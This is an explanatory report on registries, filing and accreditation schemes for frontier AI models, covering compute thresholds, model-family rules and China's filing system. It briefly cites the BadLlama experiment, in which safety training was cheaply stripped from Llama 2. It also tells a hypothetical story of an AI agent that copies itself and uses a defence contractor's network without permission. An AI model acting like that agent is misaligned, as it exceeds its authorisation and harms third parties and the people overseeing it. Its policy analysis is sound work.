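# Registries and Accreditation Schemes for Frontier AI Models

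## What is a registry of frontier AI models, and what is it for?

A registry of frontier AI models is an official record of which highly capable AI models exist, who is responsible for them and what their developers know about the risks. The word also covers the body that keeps the record and the rules for adding a model to it. Governments have long kept registries of companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices, but registries of AI models are recent, and their supporters disagree about how much registration should require.

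A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a 2023 US executive order called these systems "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act has a category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Capability is hard to measure directly, so laws usually set a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The executive order, which the next administration repealed in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

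Software engineers often use "model registry" in a different sense, to mean a private database in which a company stores its trained models and compares training runs, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a 2024 review of AI regulation. Such a database puts no legal duty on anyone, and outsiders normally never see it.

A government can authorise a sub-registry, a body that makes entries for part of the official registry, such as one region, one sector or one group of developers. The root authority authorises sub-registries, sets their common rules and can withdraw their authority. If a country let each province register the models developed there, the provincial offices would be sub-registries and the national ministry above them would be the root authority.

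### Five acts that people confuse

People debating AI law often conflate notification, registration, certification, licensing and accreditation. Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, has trained a frontier model called Heron and wants to sell access to it.

| Act | What happens | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying | Northlake tells a ministry that it is training Heron. | Nobody decides anything. The ministry now knows. |
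| Registering | Northlake files the required information. The registry enters Heron and gives it an identifier, a code that refers to Heron alone. | The registry decides whether the entry is complete. It does not decide whether Heron is safe. |
| Certifying | An independent testing firm examines Heron and states that it meets a published standard. | The testing firm judges Heron. Its statement may be voluntary or a legal requirement. |
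| Licensing | A regulator permits Northlake to sell access to Heron. Selling without permission is unlawful. | The regulator judges Heron, Northlake or both, and can refuse. |
| Accrediting | An accreditation body recognises the testing firm as competent to certify models. | The accreditation body judges the testing firm, not Heron. |

Official labels don't reliably show which of these a scheme is. China calls its system a filing, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classes it as approval before release because a company may not launch a public AI service without a filing number. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments "license" private firms, which would set technical requirements for AI developers and test whether they are met. In the table's terms, that is closer to accreditation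 because the government would be judging the private firms, not the models.

### From the 2023 proposal to the 2024 report

Hadfield begins her case for a registry of frontier models with much older registries. States recorded land and surnames in order to collect taxes, and they register companies so that anyone with a claim knows whom to sue and where to send the legal papers. Such records let officials tell what exists and who is responsible for it, which Hadfield calls "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Frontier models are less legible than cars, for example. A safety agency can buy a car, crash it and use published science to interpret the result. But companies keep most of the methods and data behind their frontier models private, and university researchers cannot afford to train comparable ones, so governments know little about these models beyond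 what the companies choose to tell them.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed national registries in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the paper. Tim O'Reilly heads a technology publishing company, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Each country would register models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. Deceptive or inadequate disclosure would bring penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, so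 a developer's customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

Registration of this kind has the legal force of a licence, because Northlake could not lawfully sell access to Heron without it. But unlike a licence, it involves no judgement of the model's merit. Heron would not have to pass a test or meet a safety standard, and a full and honest description would be enough. *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)*, a paper from the same month, went further, setting out certification, enforcement by a supervisory authority, and licences for deploying and perhaps developing frontier models.

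A year later McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the short proposal into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The report gives a registry four purposes:

- Monitoring. With entries from every leading developer, officials could follow how capabilities and risks are changing across the industry. At present each company knows its own models and guesses about the rest.
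- Enforcement. When a law applies to certain models, the registry would tell officials which ones those are and whom to contact.
- A basis for later rules. Lawmakers could aim a rule at models with a particular recorded feature, such as biological capabilities or freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and leave the others alone.
- Public expertise. Civil servants who run the registry would learn to read safety evaluations, a skill now concentrated in industry. This is one reason why the report wants governments to run the registry themselves.

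A registry with some vague or missing entries can still be useful for monitoring and training, but it is not good enough for enforcement, because the model a developer left out may be the one officials are looking for.

McKernon and colleagues distinguish registration from licensing and mandatory standards. They describe a mandatory standard as a rule about how to carry out an activity, which regulators may enforce only after a product is on sale. Under licensing, regulators decide before release who may carry out the activity at all. They think both work well in mature industries such as medicine, where people know which precautions reduce which risks. In 2024, they judged AI safety evaluations, laboratory security and incident reporting too immature for either approach. They thought a licensing office would have delayed releases and provoked developers while enforcing tests that nobody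 properly understood. Hadfield made a similar complaint in 2026, calling the usual method of probing models for dangerous behaviour ad hoc and constantly shifting.

So the argument is largely for collecting information now and writing the rules when there is evidence for them. Someone who expects serious harm soon will find that slow, since listing a model doesn't prevent it from causing harm. Hadfield's answer is that if commercial buyers must verify that a model is registered, perhaps every time their software calls on it, then suspending the registration would quickly halt the model's use. She calls this an "off-switch". But it changes what kind of thing a registry is, because an official who suspends Heron over a newly discovered danger is judging whether Heron is safe, which is a licensing decision made after release.

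### Objections and replies

Developers worry about their secrets because a registry would collect commercially valuable facts about model design and training. Some of its contents could also be dangerous if they leaked. McKernon and colleagues mention the locations of data centres, the identities of people with access to a model, and test results that could guide someone trying to misuse it. They propose keeping the registry confidential within government and letting the public look up only whether a developer has registered a given model. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because secrets held by several companies would now also be held in one government database, an obvious target for theft. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from correcting errors in the entries, since they cannot read them.

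Concerns about the burden of reporting are easier to answer, at least for large companies. The report asks mainly for information that developers already hold, and would let them group related models under shared entries. Guidance for a British register of government algorithms estimates that writing one record takes three to five hours once the information is available. A frontier entry would take longer, but hardly long enough to matter to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more on training a model. Small firms have more reason for concern. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* points out that a threshold that covers only the leading models today will cover far more later, including those of firms that may be unable to comply. Registration could also benefit some deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* describes a scheme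 by Werbach that would give legal protections to deployers of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, if they register in full.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also expresses doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate. Rules for the firm could cover its research practices, its security, and every model it builds, including those it uses only internally. A registry can partly address this concern by recording developers as well as models. The 2023 proposal, however, tied its duties to deployment and use, and Hadfield still considers it an open question whether registration should be checked when a business runs a model only for its own work.

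Opponents of regulation see registration as a first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that they intend a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that new rules should follow only where evidence shows a need. Yet they list licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models, and compulsory off-switches among the measures a registry would make possible. The 2023 proposal likewise called registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. China has already taken some steps in this direction. Pi and colleagues describe how its regulators began in 2022 with a filing duty for recommendation algorithms, extended it to generative AI, and then added detailed safety requirements. The opponents are right that a registry makes later controls easier to introduce. Whether that is a drawback depends on the quality of those controls, and a registry's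 supporters can fairly say that officials with no information would write worse ones.

Other critics fear that registers will do too little. Pi and colleagues report the charge of "transparency theater", in which a government makes a show of openness without giving anyone the means to understand or challenge what it does. The Canadian federal government's AI register, which opened in November 2025, gives the charge some support. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the register and found plenty of information about technical functions and efficiency, but little about the staff who exercise judgement over the results, the training they need or how they handle uncertainty. Citizens can learn from the register that a system exists and still have no way to contest what it does.

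Supporters of a frontier registry can reply that its purpose is to inform the state. Hadfield takes this view and leaves public transparency to other laws. Entries with little detail can also be useful when analysed together. Using the few facts that China publishes about each registered algorithm, Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the registered organisations had only one, while a handful of large firms had many. Neither reply helps if the entries are false or out of date and nobody in government notices.

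### The UK's self-declared register

The United Kingdom has tried a register with very little enforcement. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which began in November 2021, is a template and public website on which government bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It does not cover the companies that develop frontier models, so it provides evidence about how registers work but not about AI developers.

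Each body writes its own entries. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), central staff read every record before publication to check that the language is plain and the relevant fields are full. The guidance states that this is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". There is no penalty for leaving a tool out. The nearest thing to one is a question in the approval process for some government technology spending. A department that answers "no" must explain why but does not face automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

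In February 2024 ministers announced that the standard would be compulsory for central departments. The following month the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found seven published records, according to Computer Weekly. Only eight of the 32 bodies that answered its survey said they always or usually complied. A year later a parliamentary committee counted 33 records and complained that too few departments were reporting, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The total reached 59 in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a total of 125 by 2026. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool its departments had identified. The timing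 suggests that this deadline and criticism in Parliament did more to increase publication than the original requirement. The promise covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, and the register does not show which ones they overlooked.

An entry can also become outdated. In 2022 two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, registered a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed 46 risk factors and said that an impact assessment would follow before the tool came into use. Pi and colleagues found that as of 2025 nobody had added the assessment or updated the entry. The forces had put the tool on hold, which the researchers could learn only from a report by Amnesty International UK. A House of Lords committee had warned in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

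The police entry was public, so outsiders could compare it with what they knew and see that the promised assessment was missing. In the confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, outsiders could see only whether a model was registered. Officials would have to notice any missing assessment themselves, in an entry written by a company that has commercial reasons to disclose as little as possible.

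## What counts as one model, and what does its entry record?

Trained models are harder to count than cars, which are separate objects with a number stamped on each. A model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy, retrain, shrink or blend with another file. Developers' names for their models are little help, because one name can cover many models. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. By 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues, it could cover at least fifty.

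A registry needs a rule for deciding when a changed model is still the one in its records. If the rule is too strict, developers will file a new entry for every small adjustment, and officials will struggle to find the entries that matter. If it is too loose, a single entry will cover models with very different abilities.

### Six changes to one model

Suppose Northlake trains Heron with 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, registers it, and then changes it in six ways over the following year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a broad answer on whether most of these changes create a new model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. They count a model's life from the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities,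 and treat whatever the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model's life.

Northlake begins by fine-tuning Heron, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical conversations. The result is still Heron for most purposes, but a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. An official who had read the safety tests on the original Heron would know little about a version altered in that way.

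Northlake then distils Heron, training a much smaller model, Heron Mini, to imitate Heron's answers. Heron Mini has its own weights, but much of what it learned came from Heron. Under the EU's broad definition, the two may well be one model. However, the European Commission lets developers exclude the parent model's training when they calculate the compute used for a distilled model. If a regulator treated Heron Mini as a separate model, its compute total would therefore be very small, however capable distillation had made it.

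Compression is the easiest case. Northlake stores each of Heron's weights with fewer digits, so the model runs on cheaper machines and gives nearly the same answers. Nobody would call this a new model, but the file is different, which matters to anyone checking whether a running model matches its entry.

Merged models are harder to classify. Northlake averages Heron's weights with those of Kestrel, a second model of the same design that took 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The result comes from two pre-training runs, so a rule that treats each model as beginning with its pre-training run doesn't settle which model this is. The European Commission does explain how to count the compute. Northlake must include the training of both sets of weights, which gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the merging took almost no computing.

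Overnight, Northlake updates the version of Heron that customers use over the internet but keeps the name. A hospital that tested Heron in March is using a slightly different version in April. The EU guidelines treat both versions as the same model and require Northlake to keep its documentation up to date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers give every version a unique name, so that the registry at least records the change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that any definition can handle such updates well. They think requiring significant disclosures after every minor adjustment would be unworkable, while a more general test could easily miss the changes that create risks.

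Finally, Northlake builds Heron Agent, software that lets Heron search the web, run programs and set several copies of itself to work on one task. Heron's weights have not changed, yet Heron Agent can do things that Heron could not do in a chat window. EU law distinguishes a model from the AI system built around it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines from 2026 would assess several connected AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. That rule is for classifying high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, and would not put Heron Agent in a register of models.

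A registry that compared weights would therefore treat the compressed copy as new and Heron Agent as old, the reverse of what a safety official needs. Tracing each model to its pre-training run is simpler, but a model could then change greatly without getting a new entry. Testing what each version can do would work best, but McKernon and colleagues considered such tests too immature in 2024, so they turned to quantities that developers can measure.

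### Which models would have to register

McKernon and colleagues proposed that a developer should register any model that met at least one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, or a similar small unit of other data.
- The model uses at least 10^12 active parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and in some designs only a fraction of them are active at a time.
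- The developer used at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or has demonstrably made that field easier to enter. The fields were nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

They offered the numbers as an example, chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. The largest training set they knew of had 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, about a sixth of the threshold. They expected regulators to keep revising the numbers.

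The first three conditions overlap, but not completely. For many language models that use all their parameters at once, the European Commission approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10^11 parameters and 10^14 training tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, but it would still have to register because of its data.

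### How well compute tracks capability

A compute threshold makes sense if more training reliably produces a more capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this assumption weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding, and did even better with more computing power for each question. A training threshold does not count that computing power because it is used after training. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

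This evidence comes from a handful of models, not a survey, but even one highly capable model below the compute threshold shows that low training compute does not make a model safe.

Training compute has also become harder to define. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, the usual view was that pre-training used about 99% of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. Those stages often use synthetic data generated by other models, and it is not obvious whether the compute used to generate it should count. The European Commission decided that it should if the data are private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests. These rules are workable, but another government could choose different ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan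 warn that one US state's law might then cover a model that another's did not.

Better training methods gradually make any fixed compute threshold too high. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using between an eighth and a sixth of the compute.

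A fixed threshold can also become too low to pick out the frontier, because developers keep training larger models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass that figure within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, covers far more models. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above it by July 2025, according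 to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Compute is still useful as a simple first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and it will always distinguish the very largest training runs. However, it is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous.

### The model-family rule

McKernon and colleagues based their proposal for later versions of a registered model on drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register several strengths of the same medicine together, but requires a separate registration if the medicine enters the body in a different way. A developer could likewise group similar versions of a model into a model family. The registry would hold full information on the family's most capable version on each of four dimensions: parameters, training compute, training data, and specified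 dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks.

A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum on one of these dimensions by about 20%. Otherwise the developer would simply report its name. Heron took 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line for its family is 1.2 times that, or 2.4 × 10^26. If Northlake then releases a version trained with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, it reports only the name. If instead the new version took 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, Northlake must file a full entry. (Both results assume that the version does not cross the line on another dimension.)

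Heron Mini and the compressed copy would only need to be listed by name. The merged model would need a full entry if the registry counted compute as the EU does, because its total is 25% above Heron's. The registry would probably miss Heron Agent, which could trigger a full entry only through the dangerous-capabilities dimension, and developers could not yet measure that reliably.

Measurement error makes the 20% threshold imprecise. The proposal would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent assessment, so Northlake could use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, report 2.3 × 10^26 and stay within the permitted error. The EU allows an error of 30%, which is larger than the 20% step itself. The proposal also has a loophole. It compares each version with the "previously most capable model", which may itself have had to register only a name. Northlake could therefore double its compute in five steps,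 raising it by 15% each time, without filing a full entry. A registry could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full entry.

Two time limits would restrict how long a family could grow. A version released more than three years after the initial registration would need a full entry whatever its size. A model deployed more than two years after the initial registration would have to go into a new family. McKernon and colleagues wanted the two-year limit because a model from 2030 could be far more capable than one from 2027 with the same size, compute and data. They do not explain how the limits fit together. Taken literally, the two-year limit makes the three-year limit mostly redundant, since the first model in a new family would need a full entry anyway.

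Developers would still be tempted to put every model into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, all members of a family would have to share the same security requirements and open-source status. If one version became capable enough to need stronger security under some future law, every other version would need it too. Northlake would therefore have good reason to keep a harmless translation model out of Heron's family. The deterrent depends mostly on such laws, because a large family has few drawbacks while registration requires little beyond reporting.

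### When another company changes the model

The family rule covers a developer's own versions of a model, but other companies also modify models. According to the European Commission, such a company becomes the modified model's provider, the party that must meet the AI Act's obligations for it, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

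For Heron, a third of the training compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A software firm that fine-tuned Heron on hospital records would use a tiny fraction of that. If the firm could neither find out nor estimate Heron's compute because Northlake had kept it secret, the fallback for models with systemic risk would apply. That limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is twenty times lower.

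A company that passes the test normally has to document only its own modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, as Heron would, the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission. The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

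The one-third test never applies to the original developer, as the final guidelines made explicit (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025). Northlake could double Heron's training compute and, in EU terms, still have the same model with updated documents. Under the family rule, an increase of a fifth would require a full entry. The rules differ partly because McKernon and colleagues wanted to know when officials need fresh information, while the one-third test determines which company is responsible.

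Like every compute measure, the EU test can miss important changes that take little compute. Stripping the safety training from a model, as in the BadLlama experiment, takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test's threshold at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The Commission does have some room for judgement, because it assesses significant change case by case (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

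### What an entry would contain

McKernon and colleagues propose keeping every entry confidential, which seems stricter than necessary. Developers already publish some of this information, so a registry could repeat it without revealing secrets. Outsiders could then see which version was on the market and report mistakes. The table lists the main proposed fields with a suggestion for each.

| Field | What the developer would report | Should it be public? |
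|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, legal structure, address and emergency contact | Yes, except the emergency contact |
| Model | Family name, a unique name for each version, deployment date, and whether the version is on sale or recalled | Yes |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | Yes |
| Function | A few plain sentences on what the model does, other major uses, and links to published guidance | Yes, except uses that could help an attacker |
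| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters | No |
| Compute | Total FLOP for training, including fine-tuning, to within 10% | No, but companies that modify the model should be able to ask for it |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data, such as text, images of people or genetic sequences | Types only |
| Architecture | General design, number and kinds of layers, and types of input and output | No |
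| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the name of any cloud provider | No |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code | No |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer has carried out | No, apart from results already published |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches for after release, and what would make it respond | No |

Developers would have to share the results of any tests they chose to run, but they would not have to run any particular test. They also would not have to disclose where their training data came from or whether it was under copyright, because McKernon and colleagues expected heavy resistance on that point. The EU has since gone further on training data by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used, so the types of data are largely public.

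The list has no field for the models from which a model was derived. An official who discovered a dangerous flaw in Heron therefore could not easily find Heron Mini if Northlake had placed it in another family, or a model that another company had built from Heron's weights. The list also has no fields for the tools a developer supplies with the model or the amount of computing the model uses to answer a question, although both now affect what the model can do. A registry designed today should record all three.

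### Registering developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the developer. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. These developers might have to report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models. They might also have to report any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm. Nobody would need to determine whether the result was a new model, an update or a new system.

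Some risks also come from combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable in its own registry entry, but together they could pose a serious risk.

A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, employment and bankruptcy law, and with so few companies at the frontier, attempts would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. A firm that distilled Heron cheaply might never spend close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate risky models behind the frontier.

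Spending, like compute, is only a rough measure of risk, but companies change more slowly than training methods do, so lawmakers would need to revise a spending threshold less often. The case for using the developer to decide who must report is therefore strong. The case for listing developers rather than models in the register is weaker, because a hospital that must use only registered models needs to know whether Heron is registered, and an official who wants to suspend Heron has to be able to name it. New York's register lists developers. A registry could also require developers to report and list model families under each developer's name. The line between families would still matter for identification, but a developer could no longer avoid reporting by choosing where to draw it.

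### Counting AI agents

A model registry does not show who was responsible for something a model did. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with small open-source agents that probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one AI or as eighteen, but a model registry would show only one entry for the model behind them.

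Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. They consider the thick kind necessary because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, so the law will sometimes have to penalize the agent itself, and penalizing the wrong agent has no deterrent effect.

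Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would lead back to the human owners and so provide thin identification. For thick identification, they rely on incentives. The company would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need, so the managers would have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. Each surviving company would behave like a single agent, even if it were run by many copies of many different models.

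The thin half of this plan resembles ordinary company registration and looks feasible, although Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. The thick half is a prediction about how AIs would behave in a market that does not yet exist. It also conflicts with an influential view, which they quote from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, for which the law needs only thin identification.

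Either way, a register of agents would have to exist alongside a register of models, because one model can power millions of agents and one agent can use several models. The two registers would be most useful if each agent's record listed the models it runs on, so that officials who suspended Heron could find the agents that depend on it.

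## How does China's filing system divide work between national and provincial offices?

Chinese regulators register AI services rather than models or developers. A company must file a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service is offered to the public in mainland China and has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". No regulation defines those phrases, but according to Pi and colleagues, in practice they cover all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and interfaces through which other software can call a model. The requirement does not depend on training compute. The CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their technology to the public. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model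 in the country without appearing in the records, as long as it used the model only internally.

When a company wants to offer its own model, the CAC's provincial office reviews the application first and the national office makes the decision. When a company builds a product on a model already on file, the provincial office handles it alone.

### Two tracks

The older track, for algorithmic services, dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) explained that those rules were mainly about the role such algorithms play in spreading information. A company files through a national website. It first proves its identity and names an employee responsible for the algorithm. It then describes the algorithm, links it to particular products, and completes a self-assessment on a template for one of seven categories, such as ranking, search or content filtering.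 Two categories are for generative AI, one for companies that serve users directly and one for those that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu filed its ERNIE model under both.

Regulators created the track for large models after the 2023 measures. The text of the measures only requires companies to follow the existing procedure, which lets them file up to ten working days after launch. But regulators added a second, stricter procedure in which they test the model before launch. In 2024, a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later" (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). A public chatbot usually has to go through both tracks, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing".

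On the large-model track, Chinese regulators also distinguish *beian*, or filing, from *dengji*, a lighter procedure usually translated as registration.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who decides | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation, ranking, search, generative and other algorithms in public services | National office | Online forms and a self-assessment |
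| Large-model filing (*beian*) | A generative AI service that runs on the company's own model | National office, after provincial review | Documents and the model's behaviour |
| Registration (*dengji*) | A product that directly calls a model already on file | Local office | Fewer documents, with no security assessment report |

### From application to filing number

Suppose Northlake were a Guangzhou company that wanted to offer Heron to the Chinese public. A city government guide, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes six steps:

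1. Northlake contacts the provincial office and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents.
3. It assesses Heron itself and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests Heron. If Heron passes, the office sends the application to the national office. If not, Northlake changes the documents or the model and tries again.
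6. The national office reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes Northlake start again.

The documents include a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the set must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The developer also needs 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so it can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each risk in one group and 100 for each risk in another, and it must be updated weekly.

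Northlake would have to supply some test accounts with its additional content filters switched on and some without them, so that officials can see how much of Heron's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described repeated rounds of testing and fine-tuning that continued until the regulator was satisfied. There is no official account of what the testers look for, but everyone interviewed expected politically and socially sensitive content to be the main concern. Some said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other organisations. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and apply again, although some may have to keep doing this for a long time.

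Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Sheehan's description fits Guangzhou's filing procedure much better, since officials judge the model and can keep it off the market. Zhang's is closer to the lighter procedure for products built on filed models. Chinese lawyers also still dispute the legal nature of filing on the algorithm track, as Liu (2025) found in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*.

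A filing typically takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 records by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. The company then receives a number that shows where it filed. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reported that Apple's is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. It consists of a province-level location, the name of the service in Latin letters, and digits that appear to begin with a date, 16 June 2025. Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026, so it waited almost thirteen months if the date in the number is that of the application, which is a guess.

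Companies must report any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel an algorithm filing within twenty working days of closing the service. Apple's filing first covered only phones, but by November 2026 the company had added tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Qian found that new versions of a model generally do not show up in the records. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry, although R1 made the company famous. The CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when it had more than 1,100 services on file. The model-family rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed would at least have required the name of each new version.

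### What local offices decide alone

The clearest official statement of the division of labour is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the national notice of 20 November. Under the notice, local offices register applications and functions that directly call a filed model's capabilities, through a programming interface or otherwise. It does not mention national approval for these. The Guangzhou guide, by contrast, sends both filings and registrations up to the national office. The notice is the better authority because it is recent and comes from the regulator. The guide may reflect an older or purely local practice.

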